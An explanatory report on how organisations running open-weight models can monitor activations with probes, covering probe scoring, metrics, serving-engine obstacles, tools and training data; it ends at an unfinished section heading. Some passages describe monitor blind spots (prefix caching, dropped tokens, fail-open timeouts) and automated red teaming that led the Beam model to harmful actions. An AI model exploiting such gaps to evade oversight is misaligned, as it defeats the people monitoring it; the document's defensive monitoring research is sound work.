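# Can organisations that run open-weight models monitor their activations in practice?

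## What is activation monitoring, and which deployers can do it?

Activation monitoring uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, to judge what is happening in a conversation. For example, it can be used to check whether a user wants help with something harmful or whether the model is misleading someone. The monitor is usually a probe, a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. The more familiar way to monitor a language model is to have a second program read the conversation as text.

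To read activations, an organisation needs access to the model while it runs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the parameters of their flagship models private, so their customers cannot read the activations. But anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model and run them. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) notes that the download does not necessarily include the training data, source code or training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. Building a probe requires only the weights, a machine that can run them and a set of labelled examples.

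In theory, any deployer (an organisation that puts into use a model it did not train) can monitor activations. Whether it can do so on live traffic depends first on whether it runs the model itself, and many deployers do not.

### From tokens to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one: a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each list holds 8,192 numbers. The model passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 80 of them in this case. Inside a layer, a component called attention lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, and then a small feed-forward network processes each vector on its own. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

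new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation here is the vector at one layer for one token. The embedding lookup gives the word "charge" the same vector in a question about a phone battery as in a question about explosives. By the middle of the stack the two vectors differ, because attention has brought in information from the surrounding words, and a probe can detect the difference. Probe builders often read near the middle because the earliest layers still mostly reflect the word itself and the last ones lean towards predicting the next token. Finding the best layer takes testing, though. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions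 with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B at layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation (testing candidate layers on held-out portions of their data).

### The probe and its threshold

The simplest probe is linear. It turns an activation *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

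*w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, and *w* · *h* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The number *b* shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets *w* and *b* from examples that people or another model have labelled, and it doesn't change the monitored model. *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. Many properties have, roughly, a direction of their own, though nothing guarantees that a property such as harmful intent has one.

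Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced *w* = (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* = −1. A request arrives with the activation (2, −1, 0.5). The products are 2, −0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5. Adding *b* gives 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82. A second request has the activation (0.5, 1, −0.5). Its products add up to 0, adding *b* gives −1, and the score is about 0.27. The operator has to choose a threshold, which is the score at which a request triggers an alert. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first request triggers an alert, and with a threshold of 0.9, neither does.

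Real conversations have hundreds or thousands of tokens, each with its own activation, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. McKenzie and colleagues compared six. Using only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the highest score lets a single alarming word decide the matter, which worked on one set of medical dialogues and less well elsewhere. Rules that drew on every token did best, and on their development data the winner was an "attention probe", which learns how much weight each token should get in the average. (It was a narrow win: on the final test data a simpler weighting came out slightly ahead.)

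### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Imagine 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

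Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the FPR is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even at this low FPR, more than half of the 179 alerts are false, because harmless conversations are so much more common than harmful ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 8 true alerts and 100 false ones. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alerts but also loses some true ones.

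A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), covers all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a harmful conversation with a harmless one. The harmful one scores higher in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

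Papers often report AUROC because it needs no choice of threshold. But this makes it less useful to an operator, because it includes performance at false-positive rates nobody would tolerate on live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues built an attention probe to detect "high-stakes" conversations, those in which the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical advice. It averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they tried as a text monitor caught 55%.

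### What a text monitor reads, and what a probe reads

A text monitor reads what the user and the model wrote. It can be a general-purpose language model prompted to judge whether the conversation is harmful, or a smaller model fine-tuned as a classifier. It works on the output of any model, open or closed, and keeps working when the deployer switches models. A general-purpose model can also explain its verdict, which helps whoever reviews the alert.

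A probe scores the model's activations rather than its text, and it doesn't explain the score. It also works only on the model it was trained for. A *w* trained on Llama's activations is useless on DeepSeek's, where the same directions mean something else. But a probe can use information that the model has computed and not written down. McKenzie and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Detection improved when they averaged a probe's score with a text monitor's, even when the text monitor alone was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

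The larger advantage is that activation monitoring can take far less computation. A text monitor has to process the whole conversation through its own layers. If it has 8 billion parameters, that takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, by the usual rule of two per parameter. A linear probe only multiplies and adds over a vector that the monitored model has already computed to answer the user. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, that takes about 16,000 operations, a million times fewer. McKenzie and colleagues also report a difference of six orders of magnitude.

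None of the researchers lists an affiliation with Meta, so their work is also an example of outsiders probing a model they did not train. They published their data and code, so a deployer with the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model could repeat the experiment. They explicitly assume that the model is already running, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation. This is true for whoever operates the model, but for everyone else the activations are either expensive or impossible to obtain.

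### Who can read the activations

To access an open-weight model's activations, an organisation must run the model itself, which means controlling the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and serves users' requests. It doesn't need to own the hardware.

| Deployer | Who controls the inference engine | What the deployer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a shared API | The inference provider | Text, sometimes with token probabilities |
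| Renter of a dedicated endpoint | The provider, or partly the customer | Text; activations only if the service allows custom serving code |
| Self-hoster, on its own or rented GPUs | The deployer | Everything |
| Inference provider | The provider itself | Everything, for all its customers |

An inference provider is a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access to them. In August 2026 Hugging Face (2026), the main public library of downloadable models, added the provider Baseten to its site, offering Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2 among others. In the sample code, a developer sends a list of messages and gets a chat message back. Although all three models have public weights, the customer sees no more of their internals than a customer of a closed model would. A provider whose machines serve many customers at once has little reason to send activations,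 because they are much larger than the text. One layer's activations for Llama-3.3-70B take up about 16 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, compared with a few bytes for the token's text. The provider could run a probe itself and return only the score, which would add very little to the response, but then the provider would be doing the monitoring.

With a dedicated endpoint, the provider reserves machines for one customer, and whether that customer can monitor activations depends on the service. If the customer can only pick a model from a menu, it gets the same text interface as everyone else, but if it can run its own software on those machines, it is in nearly the same position as a self-hoster. A deployer has to check the contract and documentation to find out which kind of service it is buying.

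A shared-API customer can still recover activations by saving its conversations and running the transcripts through the same model on a rented machine. This is possible because the weights are public, which is an advantage over closed models, and it may be good enough for a weekly audit. It is much less attractive for live monitoring. The customer pays to process every conversation a second time, which cancels most of the probe's cost advantage, and it needs the skills of a self-hoster anyway. If the provider serves a compressed version of the model, the recovered activations will also differ somewhat from the ones behind the original answer.

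### How organisations run open-weight models

Use of open-weight models has grown very fast, and the best-documented growth is through shared APIs. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of labs through a single API. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, and that the number of inference providers on the platform rose from 78 to 131. On a similar gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, the open-weight share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin.

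Shares are lower among established companies. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on enterprise AI, puts open-source models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year before, and at only 4% of spending. (Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it has a financial interest in both sides of this comparison.) Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of AI-buying customers at Ramp, which handles business spending, paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. The figures differ mostly because they count different things, and a few developers running agents around the clock can use a large share of all tokens while making up very few of the companies counted.

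The gateway numbers cover customers who normally see only text, and they exclude self-hosters, since a bank running Qwen on its own GPUs sends nothing through OpenRouter or Vercel. The largest dataset on self-hosting comes from Wiz, a security company that inspects its customers' cloud environments. According to Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026), at least 63% of organisations host an AI model themselves. Of those, 68% got at least some of their models bundled inside third-party software, and 18% got them only that way. The other 82%, roughly half of all organisations in the data, had deployed a model deliberately. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that Wiz treats its figures as lower bounds.

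That figure is still a poor guide to how many organisations could monitor a large language model, because Wiz counts AI models of every kind, including small ones for searching documents or sorting images. Wiz's web page for the report gives a higher figure of 90% for the share running self-hosted models, but in the report itself, 90% is the share running self-hosted AI software, a much broader category.

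Surveys of buyers suggest a smaller group. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers 102 respondents who work at organisations with at least 100 employees or advise them. Among the 62 who were planning to adopt a new computing platform and named one, 8% (about five people) were considering a GPU cluster on their own premises or in a shared data centre, and 5% (about three people) were considering a self-managed open-source stack. Some of the many who named Google Cloud or Oracle may also intend to run their own models there. Perhaps more tellingly, 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, which suggests that their organisations are not close to monitoring activations.

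Developers' complaints help to explain why self-hosting is rarer than open-weight use. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey, run with Mozilla in May 2026, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of those using open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The figure hardly varied with company size, so money and staff alone do not seem to close the gap. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of users of open models name computing costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment and hosting. Only 17% complain about the models' performance. Renting from an inference provider removes most of the operational burden, but it also removes the deployer's access to the activations.

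None of these sources measures the most relevant quantity, the share of open-weight language-model traffic that organisations run for themselves. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) forecasts that companies will adopt open-weight models faster than they adopt self-hosting, because providers will handle the GPUs for them. The providers' own figures are consistent with this forecast. Together AI says that its traffic passed 400 trillion tokens a month in 2026. Fireworks says that it serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day, over 95% of them from models specialised on customers' proprietary data. Even these specialised models run on an engine that Fireworks operates.

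## How are activations read while a model serves users?

A deployer that controls the inference engine has access to the activations, but getting them out of a running engine takes work. In research it is easy, because PyTorch, the library most language-model code uses, lets a programmer attach a function called a hook to any layer. Each time the layer runs, PyTorch passes its output to the hook. With one conversation in memory, that output is a table with one row per token, so the programmer can look up any token's activation by its row number.

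Research libraries such as TransformerLens and pyvene build on this idea. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out that they run one experiment at a time and have no built-in way to handle user requests, time limits or probe failures. They are also slow, as many of them rely on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which generates text roughly ten times more slowly than vLLM. vLLM and SGLang, two of the leading open-source engines, are fast because of a series of optimisations, most of which interfere with hooks.

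### Many users' tokens in one tensor

An engine handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt, many tokens at a time, and in decode it generates the answer one token at a time. GPUs work most efficiently on many tokens at once, so the engine combines requests from different users. With continuous batching, it chooses which tokens to process at each step and stacks them in one tensor (a block of numbers), with one row per token. It may split a long prompt over several steps (chunked prefill). When one user's answer ends, the engine can use that row for another user's tokens.

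The tensor's rows aren't labelled by request, so Undercurrent, an open-source library that Khatri wrote at the company Wrynx, uses the engine's schedule to work out whose token is in each row. For each request, it looks up the prompt length (*P*), the number of tokens the model has already processed (*c*) and the number it will process in this step (*n*). The first request takes the first *n* rows, the next request takes the rows after those, and so on. Counting from 0, row *k* of a request holds the token at position *c* + *k* of that conversation. The token belongs to the prompt if *c* + *k* is less than *P*, and to the answer otherwise.

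Suppose Alice sent a prompt of 5 tokens and the model has already processed it along with the first two tokens of the answer, so *P* = 5, *c* = 7 and *n* = 1. Bob has just sent a prompt of 6 tokens, and the engine has room for 4 of them in this step, so for him *P* = 6, *c* = 0 and *n* = 4. (Real chunks run to thousands of tokens.) The tensor has five rows:

| Row | User | Position | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
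| 0 | Alice | 7 | Third token of the answer |
| 1 | Bob | 0 | First token of the prompt |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | Second token of the prompt |
| 3 | Bob | 2 | Third token of the prompt |
| 4 | Bob | 3 | Fourth token of the prompt |

Alice's answer then ends. In the second step, Bob has *c* = 4 and *n* = 2, so row 0 holds his fifth token and row 1 his sixth. A hook that still treated row 0 as Alice's would attribute the score for Bob's text to her. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt can't score Bob's prompt until this step, when that token is in row 1.

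Undercurrent repeats the calculation at every step and copies only the rows that a probe needs. It raises an error if it has no record of a request. Guessing instead could give a safety monitor a normal-looking score for the wrong person.

### Fused operations and the wrong vector

A hook can read the wrong numbers even when it finds the right row, because vLLM's version of Llama doesn't add a layer's feed-forward update to the residual stream until the next layer. The next layer combines this addition with another operation to save time, which is called fusing.

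If a token's vector is (3, 1) after the attention update and the feed-forward update is (−0.5, 2), the residual stream after this layer should be their sum, (2.5, 3). vLLM's layer returns the two vectors separately, with the update first. A hook that takes the first output therefore gets (−0.5, 2), and the probe scores it without an error.

Undercurrent does the missing addition and stores the sum in a new place, because vLLM later overwrites both parts. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that measures how probes behave on live servers, found the same pair of outputs in SGLang. To check his own captures, Khatri ran a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2, both with random weights, in vLLM and in Hugging Face's library. For each token, the vectors from the two libraries matched to within 0.1%, as the test required. A deployer can run the same check on its own model, which is worthwhile because the mistake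 is otherwise hard to notice.

Fusing also hides the attention scores, which measure how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison of two extraction tools, explains that modern attention code never stores these scores as an ordinary tensor. Probes on the residual stream don't need the scores, but some detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads) do. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) save the queries and keys, the vectors from which the model computes attention, and recalculate the scores they need afterwards.

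### CUDA graphs

The CPU normally launches each GPU operation separately. During decode, when each step processes only a few tokens, these launches take a large part of the time. Engines therefore record the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it at every step. The replay runs no Python code, so it skips ordinary hooks.

The simple remedy is eager mode, in which the engine runs without CUDA graphs, but this slows generation considerably when few people are using the server. With one user at a time, ProbeX found that it increased the time per generated token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. The better remedy is to record the copying as part of the CUDA graph. Each time the graph is replayed, the GPU copies the chosen layer's activations to a fixed place in memory, where a probe can read them. ProbeX found that this added about 0% to the time per token, and that the copied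 activations were nearly identical to those from Hugging Face's library. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B on rented A100 and H100 GPUs. The project's code is public, so a deployer with some engineering skill could repeat them.

### Models split over many GPUs

The largest open-weight models don't fit on one GPU. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of every layer. Each GPU computes only a partial result for a layer, so a hook that reads before the GPUs combine their results gets an incomplete vector. Afterwards, every GPU has the same complete vector, so a hook on each one would save duplicate copies.

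Goodfire, an interpretability company, ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on eight GPUs at a time. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers modified SGLang to read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results.

Goodfire then had to move the activations off the GPUs without holding up the model. The GPU first copies each activation to a spare area of its memory, which is quick. A separate thread moves it to the CPU's memory, and another thread sorts the rows by conversation and writes them to disk. The system handled 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine, so ten machines could process 3 billion tokens in about six hours. However, this was a batch job on existing text. It needed no decoding, so Goodfire could leave out support for CUDA graphs, which would be useful for a live chat service.

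The volume of data is a good reason to run the probe close to the model. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of activations from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, take up 268 megabytes for one 8,000-token conversation. If the probe runs on the GPU, only its scores need to leave the GPU.

### Cached prompts

Many prompts start with text the engine has already processed, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation. With prefix caching, the engine keeps the attention layers' results for that text and reuses them. The model then skips those tokens, so it computes no new activations for them.

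Prefix caching creates a blind spot for some probes. ProbeX found that when the whole prompt is in the cache, the engine recomputes only the last token. For monitors that read tokens inside the prompt, ProbeX reports a blind spot of 94.4% on a workload where many prompts shared their opening text. A probe that reads only the last token still works, because that token's activation is practically the same as it would be without caching, but probes of this kind did consistently badly in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison.

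The deployer could force the engine to recompute everything, but in ProbeX's test this cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. Saving data from the first time the model processed the text takes less computation. vLLM's built-in extraction feature stores the activations in the same kind of memory as the attention results, so the engine can retrieve them from the cache too. A probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation could save just the summary, which is much smaller. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes such a probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. In tests with prefix caching on and up to 64 gibibytes set aside for the probe's saved state, every request that the probe scored to the end had valid scores.

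The blind spot also matters less when the cached text is the deployer's own system prompt, which needs no monitoring, than when a user wrote it. Later tokens' activations still carry some information about the cached text, because attention draws on it.

### Inline and asynchronous probes

A deployer also has to decide whether generation should wait for the probe. With an inline probe, the engine waits for the result before generating the next token, so it can stop the answer there. With an asynchronous probe, the engine puts a copy of the activation in a queue and keeps generating while a separate thread runs the probe. This doesn't delay the answer, but the user may have read the harmful part by the time the probe raises an alert.

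Undercurrent supports both inline and asynchronous checks, and a deployer can combine them, for example by running an inline check at the end of the prompt and an asynchronous one throughout the answer. In a demonstration on GPT-2, Khatri trained an inline probe to detect toxic comments. The probe scored an insult at 0.991, and generation stopped after one of the 20 allowed tokens.

Stopping takes slightly longer on vLLM, because the engine schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. Khatri says to expect at least one extra token, and a few under heavy load. A more serious side effect is that if the engine waits for a probe on one conversation, it delays every user in the batch, because it processes the whole batch together.

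A slow inline probe therefore needs a time limit. In Undercurrent, the deployer sets the limit and chooses whether the answer continues unchecked ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed") when the probe exceeds it. Failing open suits a quality monitor, and failing closed suits a safety check. After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode. Khatri describes that mode as waiting as long as the probe takes, so a deployer should find out before launch what happens if a probe never finishes.

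A slow asynchronous probe fills up its queue. Undercurrent can then throw away the oldest activation, throw away the newest or make the model wait. Khatri tested all three with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to generate a token:

| When the queue is full | Activations processed, of 1,008 | Median time to the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 479 | 2.67 s |
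| Drop the newest | 503 | 2.69 s |
| Make the model wait | 1,008 | 5.96 s |

Without any probe, the last token took 2.96 seconds, so dropping activations didn't slow the answer. The slightly faster times are probably noise. But the probe missed about half the tokens. That may be acceptable for a probe that averages over a long answer, though it is risky for one meant to detect a single alarming moment.

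Alfano and colleagues use a compromise. The model keeps generating while the probe scores its tokens, but the software that receives the tokens withholds each one from the user until its score arrives. In their benchmark, this reduced throughput only slightly but delayed the first token somewhat.

### Undercurrent's overhead test

Khatri also measured how much Undercurrent slows a model down. He ran GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a laptop's CPU with Hugging Face's library. He tested it with no probe and then with up to eight, running each set-up three times. The model generated 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts. Speeds with probes were all within 7% of the speed without, and several were higher, which can only be noise. He concludes only that the overhead was too small to measure on this machine.

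The time spent inside the probes is more informative. A probe that needs about as much computation as a small trained classifier took 160 microseconds per activation, so running eight of them inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds GPT-2 took to generate each token.

Khatri gives no figures for GPUs, where generation is much faster and the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports about 113 tokens per second for a single user of Kimi K3, a far larger model, in *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*. That is roughly 9 milliseconds per token, and a delay of 1.28 milliseconds would be about 14% of it.

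The delay is longer on a busy server because Undercurrent runs inline probes one after another on the CPU. By Khatri's formula, it grows with the number of activations the probes read in each step. With 64 users and eight such probes each, the probes would read 512 activations and delay each step by about 82 milliseconds, during which nobody gets a token. A probe on the GPU could score all 64 users in one multiplication, and Khatri lists GPU-based probes among his plans. For now, a deployer can learn very little from the laptop test about the overhead on a production server.

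### The tools compared

Several tools can now read activations inside vLLM or SGLang, and the table below compares six of them. They differ most in whether they can act on a response while the model is still writing it.

| Tool | What it captures | Can it stop a response? | Tested on | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's built-in extraction | Residual stream at chosen layers | No, it saves files | Qwen3-8B in the published examples | Requires chunked prefill to be off |
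| vLLM Hook v1 (IBM) | Residual stream, queries and keys | No built-in stop; it can steer the model or return a verdict | Demonstrations, including Granite-3.1-8B | Slows down if it captures too much; settings are specific to each model |
| vLLM-Lens (UK AI Security Institute) | Residual stream | No, but it can steer the model | Models of up to a trillion parameters, on several machines | Eager mode; residual stream only |
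| DMI (University of Maryland) | Nearly all internal tensors | No | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2 families | Research preview; live monitoring still planned |
| Undercurrent (Wrynx) | Residual stream, attention and feed-forward outputs, final normalisation | Yes | Tiny models on one GPU, GPT-2 on a CPU | Eager mode; tested with a single model worker |
| Iris integration (Reflection AI) | Residual stream, which it turns into a score for every token | Yes, if the receiving software holds tokens back | Beam, 501 billion parameters, on four or five GPUs | Its probe works on one model and covers one policy |

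vLLM's own feature is the easiest to obtain, because it has come with the engine since version 0.18. It makes use of speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them. Some draft models take the main model's activations as input, so vLLM already had a way to pass them along. The feature puts a dummy in the draft model's place, which simply stores what it receives. (This presumably means that a deployer can't use a real draft model at the same time.) At first it saved activations only for the prompt. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the current documentation, adds an option to include the answer, but still presents the feature as a way to train draft models and analyse a model offline. A deployer could run a probe on the saved files shortly after each response, which is enough for review but too late to block anything.

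vLLM Hook is closer to a monitoring tool. Version 1 appeared in November 2026. It keeps CUDA graphs on by default and works with vLLM's ordinary server. One of its examples scores an agent's next step for signs of prompt injection before the agent acts, so a deployer's own code could block the action. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown as small but give no figure for it. In an analysis of the earlier version, IBM's *vLLM.hook* found that reading only the last token was much faster than vLLM's built-in feature, which also takes up GPU memory that the engine could use to serve users.

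vLLM-Lens has the best record on very large models. Its developers ran lie-detection probes on DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 across four or five machines. But they built it for research and audits, and it returns the activations only once a response is complete. According to ProbeX, it also forces the whole engine into eager mode. The penalty for this depends on the workload: in a large batch job on one GPU, vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than vLLM alone, much less than the penalty ProbeX measured for eager mode with a single user.

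*DMI* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) captures the most data. It uses a GPU buffer that empties in the background, and it keeps CUDA graphs on. In the paper's own benchmark on Qwen3-4B, DMI collected about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's built-in feature, with 15 to 17 times less overhead at the batch sizes reported. The extra data is valuable to researchers who don't yet know which layer matters, but a deployer with a finished probe needs only one or a few layers and would have no use for most of it.

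In Khatri's October 2026 comparison of seven tools, Undercurrent is the only one that fully supports stopping a response based on a probe's output. The comparison leaves out vLLM Hook, vLLM-Lens and DMI, but none of these has a built-in way to do this. Undercurrent's support for vLLM is experimental and covers only one minor version. It relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so an update could break it. Undercurrent also doesn't yet work with vLLM's standard server command alone, so deployers have to build it into their own server.

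The Iris integration has passed the most realistic test. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam for up to 64 simultaneous users on SGLang, with CUDA graphs, prefix caching and speculative decoding switched on. They also provide instructions for vLLM, but they measured speed only on SGLang. Reflection AI built the model, the probe and the integration, so the test shows that live monitoring works for a developer with its own engineers. An outside deployer could start from the published instructions, but for any other model it would need to train a new probe and check that the hook reads the right vector.

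### New architectures need new hooks

Even a well-tested hook can stop working when the deployer changes models. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support for the model on 27 July 2026, the day its weights became public. Deployers with enough hardware could serve it straight away, but they could not necessarily read its activations.

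All the methods above rely on each token having one residual stream. Kimi K3 replaces this with attention residuals, which store outputs from earlier in the network and let later layers use a mix of them instead of one plain sum. LMSYS reports that this broke assumptions in SGLang's standard code for passing data between layers, and that its engineers had to write special versions of some parts for this model.

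"The residual stream at layer 31" no longer has an obvious meaning, because a probe could read either the mix that enters the layer or what the layer adds to the bank. Only testing can show which vector works better for a given property. The mix may also be hard to access. In its preview of Kimi K3 support, vLLM (2026) describes code that fuses the residual update, the mixing and the normalisation that follows, so the vector a probe needs may never be in memory for a hook to copy. Undercurrent's fix for Llama, adding two outputs together, doesn't automatically apply here. If a layer returns its output in an unfamiliar form, Undercurrent stops with an error, but a simpler hook might produce meaningless scores.

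Caching also works differently for Kimi K3, because 69 of its 93 layers replace the usual attention with a method that compresses all the tokens so far into one fixed-size state. The model overwrites this state at each token, and SGLang saves copies of it only at certain points. If a new prompt stops matching a cached one between two of those points, SGLang goes back to the last copy before the mismatch and reprocesses the tokens after it. A probe that keeps a running summary could then count those tokens twice, unless its summary is restored to the same point.

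The tests of vLLM-Lens on Kimi K2.5 are weak evidence that it works on models with attention residuals, because K2.5 had none. Goodfire did get monitors for cyber misuse working on Kimi K3, and published the work in October 2026, about three months after the weights came out. Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire has not openly released the integration, so a deployer wanting the same monitors would probably have had to write its own.

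## What data and skill does it take to build a probe?

A serving tool provides activations, but the deployer has to supply its own probe. The deployer first writes a policy defining what counts as harmful, then gathers and labels conversations. Next, it chooses which activations to read and how to combine them over tokens, trains the probe, sets its threshold and puts it into use. When the model or the traffic changes, the deployer repeats some of these steps.

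The work needed to build a probe varies widely. Khatri trained a toxicity probe on a laptop to demonstrate Undercurrent. Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which detects attempts to use Beam for hacking, took far more work.

| | Khatri's toxicity probe | Iris Cyber Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored model | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Beam, 501 billion parameters |
| Training examples | 1,400 comments | 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations |
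| Who labelled them | Crowd workers, for an existing dataset | Language models following a written policy |
| What the probe reads | One layer, last token only | One layer, every token |
| Parameters in the probe | 769 | 349,697 |

Khatri took 2,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments that crowd workers had rated. Half were toxic, meaning they had a toxicity score of at least 0.5. He trained a linear probe on GPT-2's activation at the last token, using 1,400 comments for training, 300 to decide when to stop, and 300 for testing. He did this for five layers, and the test AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. Each run took about four minutes on the laptop's CPU, nearly all of it spent collecting activations.

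The code is public, so an engineer who knows Python could probably repeat all this in an afternoon. But Khatri warns that the result is not a usable toxicity detector. GPT-2 is small, the raters had biases, and he didn't test whether people could evade the probe. The probe was also quick to build because other people had already defined toxicity and labelled the comments. A deployer that wants to detect something more specific has to write the definition and label the examples itself.

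### Writing the policy

Cyber misuse is hard to define because attackers and defenders use many of the same methods. A network scan can be part of a security test or the start of a break-in. Alfano and colleagues drew their scenarios from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and HackTricks, an online hacking handbook. Their policy treats writing a patch as always harmless, and deploying a worm or stealing credentials as always harmful. It treats penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious.

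The full policy contains 42 detailed questions, each with examples of what it includes and excludes. It also specifies that a harmful request counts as harmful even if the model refuses it, that the refusal itself counts as harmless, and that calling a job a training exercise doesn't automatically excuse it.

A deployer could start from such a policy but would have to adjust it. For example, a bank may want an alert whenever someone uses its customer-service assistant to scan a network, but at a company that sells penetration tests, the same rule would flag the staff's ordinary work.

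### Gathering conversations

Ordinary traffic is a poor source of harmful examples. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a deployer has to search about a million conversations to find a thousand harmful ones. In the Iris training set, 46% of the conversations contain something harmful, which required combining several sources. About 53% of the full set came from deployment data, 33% from Reflection's automated red teaming (attacks on the model to find its weaknesses), and 14% from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake.

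In the automated red teaming, the attacker is a language model that is given an objective and a description of the computer systems involved. It talks to the target model, which has tools and tries to carry out the task. The attacker can send messages, plant text in a tool's output, or go back to an earlier point and try something else. The tools either run in an isolated container or are simulated by another language model, which makes up their output. Alfano and colleagues tested the attacker on 100 harmful objectives, allowing up to 256 queries for each. It got Beam to do something harmful in 84 cases, compared with 54 for PAIR, an older automated method. Both attackers ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a deployer wouldn't need a frontier laboratory's private model to generate similar data.

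Simulated tools worked nearly as well as real ones for training, which saves a lot of engineering, but synthetic conversations were a poor substitute for real ones. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe only on synthetic data and another on a mixture that included deployment and vendor data, each on about 320,000 chunks. They scored both using AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10% and rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5. The mixture raised the score from 0.698 to 0.836 on deployment and vendor conversations, and lowered it only from 0.937 to 0.930 on synthetic ones. A deployer that can use its own logs should therefore include them, even if most of its harmful examples have to be synthetic.

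Some deployers can't train a probe on real customer data. Goodfire helped Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, detect personal data in text before sending it to outside providers. According to the notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, the team was not allowed to train on real customers' personal data. It had to train on synthetic data and hope that the detector would work on real text in English and Japanese.

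### Labelling chunks

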